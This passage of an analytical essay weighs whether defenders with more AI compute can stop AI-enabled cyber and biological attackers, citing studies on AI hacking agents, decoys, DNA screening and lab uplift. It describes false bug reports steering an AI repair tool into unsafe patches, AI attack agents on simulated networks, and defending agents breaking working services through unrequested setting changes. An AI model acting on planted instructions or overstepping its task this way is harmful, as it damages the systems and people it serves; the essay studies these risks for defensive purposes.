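A share of compute is also a poor measure of capability because people can copy a trained model. If a developer uses 10,000 units of compute to train a model and then publishes it, a criminal with one unit can run far fewer copies than the developer, but each copy is just as capable.

The criminal does have to wait for someone to publish a model that good. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Positive Technologies study put the gap at 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant.

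By all these estimates, the gap is well under two years and probably under one. The estimates could understate it, since developers may tune their models to do well on popular tests. They also don't cover the cost of running the models, and the largest open-weight models need far more than a gaming card. But an attacker who needs one good model for a week can rent the hardware.

The gap gives defenders some lead time, and whether it is enough depends on how quickly they can make repairs. If one developer keeps a dangerous model closed but another publishes an equivalent four months later, attackers only have to wait until then. The length of the wait depends mostly on what a few well-funded companies decide to publish, and little on the attackers' own budgets.

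### How quickly old capabilities get cheaper

Without open-weight models, small groups would still catch up with old capabilities, but much more slowly. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and software let each dollar buy more effective compute. More people can then afford to train a model of a given standard, which they call the access effect. Everyone can also train a better model than before on the same budget, which is the performance effect.

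For example, suppose training a model with capability A takes 1 unit of effective compute, B takes 100 and C takes 10,000. A small group can afford 1 unit and a large developer can afford 1,000, so the group can train A and the developer can train B. If efficiency improves tenfold, the developer can afford 10,000 units and train C, while the group can afford 10 and still train only A. If efficiency improves 100-fold, the group can train B as well.

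The developer stays ahead by the same factor of 1,000. But as the paper's protein example showed, a better model can't always undo the harm that a weaker one makes possible, so the lead may give only advance warning. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore recommend that large developers look for dangerous capabilities in their new models and that governments prepare for those capabilities to become widely available.

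How much time this gives them depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the gain each year is a factor *g*, a fixed capability becomes ten times cheaper after

12 × log 10 / log *g* months.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better software halves the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster. *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50.

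| What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Months until ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Training, slowest estimate | 1.8 times | 47 |
| Training, central estimate | 2.8 times | 27 |
| Training, fastest estimate | 5.3 times | 17 |
| Use, slowest task | 9 times | 13 |
| Use, median task | 50 times | 7 |
| Use, fastest task | 900 times | 4 |

At the central rate, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost $1 million in a little over two years. At the median rate for use, an automated attack that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 in seven months. The training figures leave out improvements in chips, which would shorten that time. The prices for use partly reflect competition between sellers, and the fastest declines were recent when Epoch measured them, so those declines may not last.

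Small groups may also benefit less than the table suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the software gains they could explain depended on scale. The biggest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over older designs grows with compute. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than assumed. This dependence on scale strengthens the performance effect and weakens the access effect.

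In the example, the small group needs a 100-fold gain before it can train B, which takes about 53 months at the central rate. If a developer publishes an open-weight model with capability B, the group can have it after four to seven months. Releasing open weights can thus reduce the defenders' lead time from years to months. Zuckerberg would answer that the defenders get the model too and have far more compute to run it on. The strength of that answer depends on what the extra compute can do.

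### What extra compute buys on one task

Extra compute improves AI models' performance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science when models can use more compute before answering. The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect on hacking in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending.

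With a budget of 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which required no extra skill from the attacker, improved the models' results by up to 59% across the institute's tests. A gain of that size would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps. Each doubling of the budget raised performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

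On a scale like this, a large advantage in compute looks much smaller. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about six steps, a defender with 8,000 times the attacker's compute is only about 23 steps ahead, and an attacker who uses ten times as much compute makes up about six of them.

Using a better model can help more than using more tokens. Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same network. With 100 million tokens, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and it completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 would have needed roughly 13 times as many tokens to average 22 steps, if its progress had continued at the same rate. This is a rough extrapolation from one test, but it suggests that a lead of a few months can matter as much as a large advantage in compute.

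The test also shows that a small budget can be enough for an attack. At the mixers' prices, 100 million tokens cost between $10 and $2,500. Once a model can complete an attack at that price, almost any criminal can afford to try it. Running the same attack a thousand times helps a defender only if the defender uses it to find and repair weaknesses.

The defenders' extra compute should be most useful for finding weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has enough compute to run a model 100 times on a program, and the defender has enough for 10,000 runs. Some flaws are easy for the model to find and others are hard. If the runs are independent, the results are as follows.

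| Chance that one run finds the flaw | Attacker finds it | Defender finds it | Attacker finds it and defender misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |

So the thousandth run can find flaws that the first hundred missed, and if a defender has 100 times the attacker's compute, any single flaw is very unlikely to be missed by the defender and found by the attacker. This is the strongest argument that more compute can improve safety. But in a program with 1,000 flaws of medium difficulty, the attacker would still find about four that the defender had missed. The result also assumes that the defender searches first and that everyone installs the repairs. If nobody has searched a hospital's old software, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding each of its easy flaws.

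The runs also aren't really independent. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, and some problems may be beyond a model however often it tries. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two with a fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five and left the other 63 unsolved. Those attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution.

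Mathematicians had already failed to solve these problems, so most security work is presumably easier. But the same could happen to a defender who needs a new idea, such as a treatment for an unfamiliar disease. Extra compute is most valuable when the model has a small but real chance of success on each attempt and someone can easily check the result. If the model nearly always succeeds, both sides can succeed with little compute. If it has no chance, more compute won't help either side until a better model is available.

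### How much of the compute goes to defence

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of AI compute that goes to defence. Epoch AI's estimates for the leading developers combine the compute used for research, training and running finished models, without separating out security. Even a company's own count would be hard to interpret, because the same coding assistant may both write new features and repair security flaws.

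The missing number, the share of compute devoted to defence, could change the result enormously because only that compute counts. The advantage of 8,000 to 1 over the imagined terrorists falls to 80 to 1 if the owners devote 1% of their chips to defence, and to 8 to 1 if they devote 0.1%. An advantage of 8 to 1 wouldn't be enough even if stopping an attack took only ten times as much compute as mounting it. The owners could increase their defensive compute many times over without buying more chips, but they would have to take it from paying customers or from training their next models.

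## Contests between attacking and defending AI systems

Moving compute from paying customers to defence is worthwhile only if AI defends well. One way to test this is to have AI systems attack and defend the same computers at the same time. Few researchers have done this. It is more common to test attackers on undefended computers, or defenders on records of an attack.

### Fifteen-minute matches

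DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, demonstrated automatic repair of software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could make repairs while another AI was attacking. They ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, which are AI models that can run commands on a computer by themselves.

In each match, the two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another attacking its rival's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams scored points for breaking in and for keeping their own services running. There were 46 computers to defend in total, two per match.

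| Result | Computers | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and every service stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders patched flaws on nearly twice as many computers as the attackers broke into. If the true success rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so it is statistically significant.

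The defenders lost their lead when a patch counted only if every service also stayed available. Under that rule, they succeeded on 11 computers and the attackers on 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke working services. Such outages may do the same harm as an attack, for example if a hospital takes its patient records offline to close a security hole.

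There were too few matches to prove that the two sides were equally good. The results are compatible with attackers succeeding 22 percentage points more often than defenders, or 14 points less often.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a successful defence. The attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only seven of those met the strictest definition. The other 26 didn't qualify because the defender patched nothing or a service went down. An owner who cares only about keeping intruders out would count all 33, although the attacker may have failed on some of them only because it ran out of time or never found a flaw.

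The rules helped both sides in different ways. Defenders started with administrator passwords, while attackers knew only the other computer's network address. Defenders also got credit for patching a single flaw, even if others remained. But they had only minutes to secure a computer they had never seen. Attackers were short of time too. Of the 13 that got in, six captured the first of two hidden files and only one took full control of the computer. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, so they weren't fully autonomous.

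Balassone and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. That conclusion is reasonable for these matches, which showed no clear advantage for attackers, but the results are weaker evidence about companies that take weeks to install a patch. They also urged defenders to adopt the software used in the matches, which came from Alias Robotics, the employer of the paper's first two authors.

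### Attackers with nobody to stop them

AI attackers look more capable in tests where nobody is defending. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, but the network had no defender. The institute also built a seven-step attack on an industrial control system for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both attacks.

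An active defender has many chances to notice a long attack. Suppose a monitoring system has a 5% chance of detecting the intruder at each step and cuts it off immediately. An attacker that never made a mistake would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time, or 3% of the time if the chance of detection were 10% per step. A model that completes three in ten attempts when nobody is watching would succeed about 6% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

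This calculation may overestimate the defenders' chances. An attacker that expects monitoring could choose steps that are harder to detect, and an intruder caught at step 31 may already have done most of the damage. But the calculation does show why a success rate on an undefended network can't be used as the chance of breaking into a defended one. The institute's tests are better evidence that a model has the skills for an attack than that the attack would work.

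Breaking into a network may also be easier for AI attackers than moving through it. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes a test of ten leading models by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity. All ten broke into the test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. If this is typical, defenders may gain more by monitoring activity inside a network than by trying to perfect its outer defenses. Ensign sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in how companies respond to such results.

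AI can also help human attackers, but here the measured effect has been smaller. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, participants of varying skill attempted three complete attacks, and researchers gave AI tools to only half the participants. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants finished the attacks.

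The models in that experiment included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. The stronger models in the UK tests came out later, so RAND's result is weak evidence about what people could do with AI now. But it still shows that a model's skill at separate tasks doesn't automatically let its user carry out a whole attack.

### Defenders reading the logs

Other tests involve only the defender. Security Today (2026) reported that the security company Simbian asked 11 models to find evidence of attacks in realistic computer records, and none reached the pass mark. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. It found 63% of the evidence that attackers were preparing their resources, but only 25% of the evidence that they were collecting data.

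A model that misses half the evidence can still catch more than half the attacks, because a single trace may be enough for an investigator to start with. If an attack leaves ten traces and the model has an independent 46% chance of spotting each one, it will miss all ten only about 0.2% of the time. In practice the traces aren't independent, and the defender also has to distinguish them from thousands of harmless events.

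Simbian argued that defence is inherently harder for AI because attackers have a clear sign of success, such as gaining full control of a computer. This could weaken the claim that well-intentioned AI systems will protect people if they have most of the resources. An attacker who runs 100 copies of a model can see immediately which one got in, but a defender who runs 100 copies on the same records gets 100 lists of suspicious events and has to work out which are right.

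Extra compute may therefore be less useful for spotting intruders than for finding software flaws, where a defender can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Simbian's benchmark measures no attackers, so it doesn't prove this, but it suggests that defenders can't assume more compute will help with every part of their job.

### Decoys

Defenders can make intruders easier to spot by planting decoys, such as a file of false passwords. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. One inexpensive decoy can expose many attackers, which should keep the cost of defence low.

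AI attackers seem to fall for decoys easily. In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 tested 21 models on 174 samples of material that an attacker might see while exploring a system, such as lists of files. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time. Human attackers had done so 37% of the time in an earlier study with 47 participants.

With several decoys, the relative difference would grow. If an attacker decides independently whether to take each of three decoys, a model with a 78.5% chance of taking each one would avoid them all only 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a person with a 37% chance.

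The models often recognised the decoys but attacked them anyway. When a model mentioned in its reasoning that something might be a trap, it still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked the decoy in 73% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick recognised a trap in only 10%, but attacked the decoy almost as often, in 68% of cases.

The test's design may explain some of this. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model gave a single answer, without tools or memory of earlier steps. It only had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. It wasn't removed from the system for choosing badly, so the test did little to encourage caution.

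The models also identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the human attackers. Overall, they marked about 1.8 times as many real weaknesses and 2.1 times as many traps as the humans did. Much of their apparent gullibility may therefore be a tendency to try whatever looks promising, which is sensible for an attacker that can try many things at once and loses little by getting caught.

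For the same reason, decoys didn't protect the real targets from the models, though they had made human attackers 22% less likely to go after real weaknesses. Horizon3 recommends using decoys as alarms and assuming that the real target is still under attack.

Newer models may also be harder to fool. Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. GPT-5.4 took it 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. But these are only two families of models, and even the latest versions did much worse than people. Horizon3 emphasises that more capable models weren't reliably better at resisting, and one small model, Foundation-Sec 8B, took the bait only 63% of the time.

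Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told The Straits Times that well-placed decoys and a quick response could "render AI attackers completely obsolete". He acknowledged that a capable attacker might recognise the decoys, and also recommended patching and access limits. Horizon3 sells automated security testing, which is a reason for caution about the stronger claim.

Attackers can prepare for decoys, too. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers that had been taught the telltale signs of a decoy correctly identified 97% of the decoy systems, up from 19%.

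However, warning attackers about decoys can sometimes help the defender. hrbrmstr describes a test by another company, Tracebit, in which AI attackers were much less successful when told that decoys might be present. An attacker that knows what a decoy looks like can avoid it, but one that knows only that decoys exist may waste effort or avoid real targets. This difference could explain why the findings conflict, but nobody has tested that directly.

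### Repairing the flaw

None of these results shows how much a decoy adds once the defender has repaired the real weakness. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this on a mock database, running 20 sessions with each of three defences against a small open-weight model as the attacker.

| Defence | Attacker stole the records | Defence detected and blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None: the real password was exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
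| Flaw repaired | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Flaw repaired and a false password planted | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The repair prevented the thefts, and the decoy caught the attacker. Detection is still valuable because an undetected attacker who fails here can move on to something else. But a defender who plants decoys without fixing the real flaw may gain very little. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored the decoys and used the real password.

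The experiment ran only 20 sessions, so the absence of thefts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. A stronger model might also have found another way in. The attacker was told where to look, so the experiment only tested whether it could exploit a known weakness.

A decoy can also catch a legitimate AI. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct password but tried the false one anyway, and the system locked it out. This would be a bigger problem if benevolent agents greatly outnumbered malicious ones, because each alarm would be less informative unless developers taught their agents to leave decoys alone. Suppose 1,000 legitimate agents and one attacker use a system. If 1% of the legitimate agents use the decoy, the defender gets ten false alarms for at most one real one.

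Automatic responses therefore need to be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system blocked a suspicious user for 15 minutes instead of shutting everything down. In a test with a real decoy system, it refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of when the suspicious login began, while another user completed all 100 requests normally.

The consulting company Booz Allen reports a much larger effect from combining decoys with active responses. It gave several AI attackers two hours each and found that its strongest defence reduced their success by more than 95%, compared with having no decoys. Booz Allen was testing a defence that it sells. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the decoys, because the defence also acted against attackers.

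### What it costs to screen harmful contributions

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that defending software against harmful changes costs about a thousand times as much as slipping them in, and that automated defences detect only around 62% of them. If *k* were really about 1,000, it would cancel most of the advantages in computing power that defenders might have.

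Many software projects let anyone report a bug, and an AI tool can read the report and write a patch. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) sent such a tool 51 false reports about copies of five popular projects. Some reports were meant to make the software unsafe or leak secrets, while others were meant only to waste time and computing power. The tool wrote a patch every time, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

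| Task | Average cost per report | Compared with the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a false report | $0.0003 | 1 |
| Screening a report with the best single filter | $0.0027 | 9 times |
| Running the repair tool | $0.87 | about 3,000 times |

The thousandfold difference is between the cost of writing a report and the cost of running the repair tool. But running the tool is the process the attacker exploits, not a defence against the attack, and the project also pays for it on honest reports. The cost of screening is a better measure of the cost of defence, and it was only about nine times the attacker's cost.

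Even a ratio of nine is too low for a project that has to screen every report to find the few malicious ones. If one report in 100 is malicious, the project spends about $0.27 on screening for each malicious report, roughly 900 times what the attacker spent. Still, screening a million reports would cost only about $2,700, which a large company could easily afford.

The bigger problem is that screening doesn't work very well. The best single filter caught 47% of the false reports. The 62% that Happe, Cito and Wachter cite is the share caught by at least one filter when all of them are used, which also produces more false alarms. Adding automated review of the finished patches raised the share with at least one warning to about 73%.

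The defences did better against the most dangerous reports. All the filters and the review together flagged 33 of the 38 attempts to make the software unsafe or leak secrets, but only 4 of the 13 attempts to waste resources. Still, if an attacker sends ten dangerous reports and each has an independent 87% chance of being flagged, there is a 76% chance that at least one goes unflagged.

A warning also helps only if somebody reads it. The automated reviewer put many of its warnings in comments it marked as low confidence, and a person had to decide whether they mattered. The researchers thought a person who looked closely could have stopped most of the attacks. For a project run by a few volunteers, the scarce resource is therefore likely to be their attention, which more computing power can't directly replace.

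### The resource advantage that nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests whether defenders win when they have far more resources than attackers. In the UK tests, researchers varied the attackers' compute, but there were no defenders. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, both teams had the same model and the same amount of time.

The teams used different numbers of tokens, which gives weak evidence about the effect of resources. The team whose agents read more tokens won five of the 11 matches that had a winner, which is about what you would expect by chance. But the difference was always less than twofold, and the agents may have used more tokens because they were in trouble. These matches therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of a hundredfold advantage.

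The experiments also leave out much of what makes defence difficult. The defenders in the matches knew which computer to protect and had full permission to change it. They didn't have to get a warrant, persuade an owner to install a patch or work out which of a thousand hospitals was the target. The rules also prohibited attackers from trying to destroy systems or knock them offline, which real attackers may want to do. On the other hand, real attackers have to find a worthwhile target and avoid arrest, and real defenders can spend months preparing.

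A more useful experiment would keep the attackers' compute fixed and give defenders the same amount, then 10 times as much, then 100 times as much. If the raffle formula were right, the attackers' chance of success would fall from 50% to about 9% and then 1%. If the defending agents kept breaking their own services, or all missed the same flaw, the attackers' chance would fall much less. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with 100 computers to defend and let the attackers choose which one to attack, to see how much of the defenders' advantage remains.

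## Tests and trials in biology

Extra compute should help defenders most when they can do the whole job on computers. They can't do that with disease, which makes it the hardest case for the claim that well-intentioned AI with more resources can keep malicious AI in check. AI may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease keeps spreading.

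A pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) spreads without further work or spending by the attacker, while every dose of vaccine needs ingredients, a factory and someone to give the injection. Computer viruses also copy themselves, but copying a software patch costs almost nothing.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and making and delivering a vaccine costs $10 per person. Vaccinating 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, so *k*, the ratio of the vaccination cost to the attack cost, would be 80,000. The world could afford that once, since $80 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's economic output. But the work would still take months, even with the money available.

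### From design to injection

Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unofficial wiki page. Chinese scientists published the sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first of these vaccines in December, about 330 days later. If the design took three of those days, an AI that produced it instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1%.

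The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. The work after the design would then have to take about 70% less time. On day 100, the vaccine would only be ready for its first authorisation and for large-scale manufacture, so most people would still be waiting for a dose.

AI could help with some of the later steps, for instance by predicting which candidates will fail. But even a thousand times as many chips wouldn't shorten the weeks that volunteers' immune systems take to respond to a vaccine, or the time researchers need to see who falls ill.

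Suppose 1,000 people have a new disease when scientists identify it, and infections double every week. By day 100, about 20 million people would have caught it. Unless something slowed its spread, everyone would have caught it after about five months, well before a vaccine arrived if it took as long as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders would therefore much rather stop an attack before it starts. One opportunity comes when someone orders DNA. Many of the companies that make DNA for researchers use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *The Paraphrase Project*, by a group led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann, describes this step as a "choke point", because an AI-designed protein is only information until somebody makes the DNA for it.

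The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that three scientists ran a small trial in 2023 to test whether AI could disguise a dangerous DNA order. They used AI to rewrite the sequence of a known toxin and sent the results to four DNA companies. Nearly all of the rewritten sequences passed the screening. A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council told the scientists that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

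The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the screening. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous variants. The counts may differ because many of the redesigned proteins probably wouldn't have worked.

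The software developers then repaired their tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that before the repair, some tools detected the redesigned sequences reliably and others didn't. Afterwards, the tools flagged an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated more likely to work.

This is a good example of a shared defence, because a few developers repaired their software and every company using it could benefit. The developers also had lead time, because the researchers worked with them before publishing. The success supports Zuckerberg's view that defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find weaknesses. However, it depended on cooperation and secrecy, and there is no sign that a large advantage in compute mattered.

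Screening with a 3% gap can still work against an attacker who keeps trying, if companies investigate alarms and warn one another. If each variant has an independent 3% chance of getting past the software, someone who orders 20 has a 46% chance of getting at least one through, but also sets off about 19 alarms.

Alarms take people's time to investigate, and many are false. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a separate test of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of the results wrongly suggested a resemblance to something dangerous. Screening also protects only where companies do it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes screening as making known pathogens harder to obtain from participating suppliers.

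Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave the repaired tools a harder test. Two of the four tools handled it without changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. The team concluded that the repaired software works against today's widely used design tools. They also pointed to laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that those design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes detection.

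But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI improves, because it detects dangerous proteins by their resemblance to known ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does would be a better defence, but nobody has a version ready to use. The defenders are ahead for now, but staying ahead depends on finishing that software before design tools make the current screening ineffective.

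### Novices in a laboratory

An attacker who gets the right materials still needs the skill to use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI provides that skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly split the participants into two groups, so that 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

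The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
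| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making success anything from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

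Some results suggested that AI helped. In growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it.

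The trial made the job easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the tasks into a single project. In other ways it made the job harder, because they had only eight weeks, no help from other people and just four hours of training in using AI. The trial included no experts, and according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled attackers more efficient.

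Even a modest effect could matter if enough people try. Suppose ten people attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI makes each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%, or to 23% if the multiplier is at the top of its interval. Nobody knows the true number of attempts or chance of success, so these figures only illustrate how the risk would grow.

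### What has changed since the trial

The participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to GPT-5 only on the 28th day. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, including those that did so well in the hacking tests. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and pointed to newer AI systems built for biology that make fewer errors.

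Better models won't necessarily make novices much better in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94% of experts in a written test on troubleshooting virus experiments. The novices who could consult it still mostly failed, and those who used AI more didn't do better. The novices may not have known what to ask or been able to recognise a wrong answer.

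More worryingly, Bengio and colleagues report that in another trial, AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues note that most such trials have tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. AI may therefore be much better at helping someone plan an attack than carry it out.

In 2025, OpenAI treated two of its systems as having "High capability" in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Neither company had definitive evidence that its models could help a novice make a weapon, but both acted because they couldn't rule it out.

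Such safeguards offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can remove them, and many specialised tools never had any. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards.

### Two views of the danger

Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the think tank RAND. According to its subtitle, the study identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries". That is a useful starting point but weaker support than a measured value of *k*.

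Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares this view. He has written of "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though The Course Correct notes that he thought better technology might eventually favour defence.

In the essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them. He suggests this may be because doing such damage is less profitable than hacking. He also expects governments to find physical materials easier to control than knowledge.

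Past attacks have been rare, which suggests that few people want to carry one out. This is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If an event hasn't happened in 50 years, its probability could still be as high as 6% a year. The record also comes from a time when few people had the necessary skills, and AI could change that.

Zuckerberg's point about materials has better support. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had access to a great deal of knowledge and still mostly failed, and the DNA study showed that companies can make it much harder to get past a physical bottleneck. But controlling materials is a different remedy from having more compute. It works because a limited number of suppliers can refuse orders, and it would work even if attackers had more chips than everyone else.

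The alternative is to restrict knowledge, which could hinder useful research. A RAND researcher told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that biological data is open because biology is "for discovery and saving lives". She proposed tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most dangerous datasets. Wittmann's team already uses tiers for its own data. However, scientists without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

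Zuckerberg proposes waiting for harmful examples before changing strategy. This is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where early cases do limited damage and provide a warning, but the first harmful example in biology could be a catastrophic pandemic.

### Defences against any pathogen

Some defences don't require anyone to know which pathogen is coming. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* (2025) considers three catastrophic cases: a pathogen that spreads fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment and threatens plants and animals as well as people. It examines the requirements and costs of respirators, air cleaning, safe zones and networks for detecting unfamiliar pathogens. It gives particular attention to protecting workers in essential services such as healthcare.

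Such defences can be effective even if they often fail. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection produces about 59,000 new cases. If air filters and respirators stop half of all infections, each person infects 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round produces about 58 new cases. If they stop two-thirds, the outbreak stops growing.

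This partly reverses the argument that an attacker has to be lucky only once. A disease has to spread repeatedly to cause a pandemic, and when a filter prevents one infection, it also prevents all the infections that would have followed from it. An attacker who infects one building may still kill people there, but preventing a pandemic doesn't require a perfect defence in every building.

Early detection helps for the same reason. If infections double every week and a disease is found three weeks sooner, one-eighth as many people have it when the response begins. AI could help by searching large amounts of genetic data for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. But the warning saves lives only if governments act on it and people already have equipment to protect themselves.

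Filtering indoor air would do much less against a pathogen that persists outdoors. The Course Correct argues that accelerating defensive technology is most straightforward against a lone terrorist, where it is clear who is attacking and who is defending, but that it is unlikely to do much to stop a great power. A state could study its rival's filters and detectors and look for a way around them.

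### Time runs out before money

When a defence begins only after an attack, the first assumption to fail is that it can be used in time. Governments could afford the vaccine in the example, and would probably pay far more during a deadly pandemic, but they couldn't skip the trials however much they spent. The assumption that computing power can be converted into defence is also weak here, because most of the delay comes from work that chips can't do.

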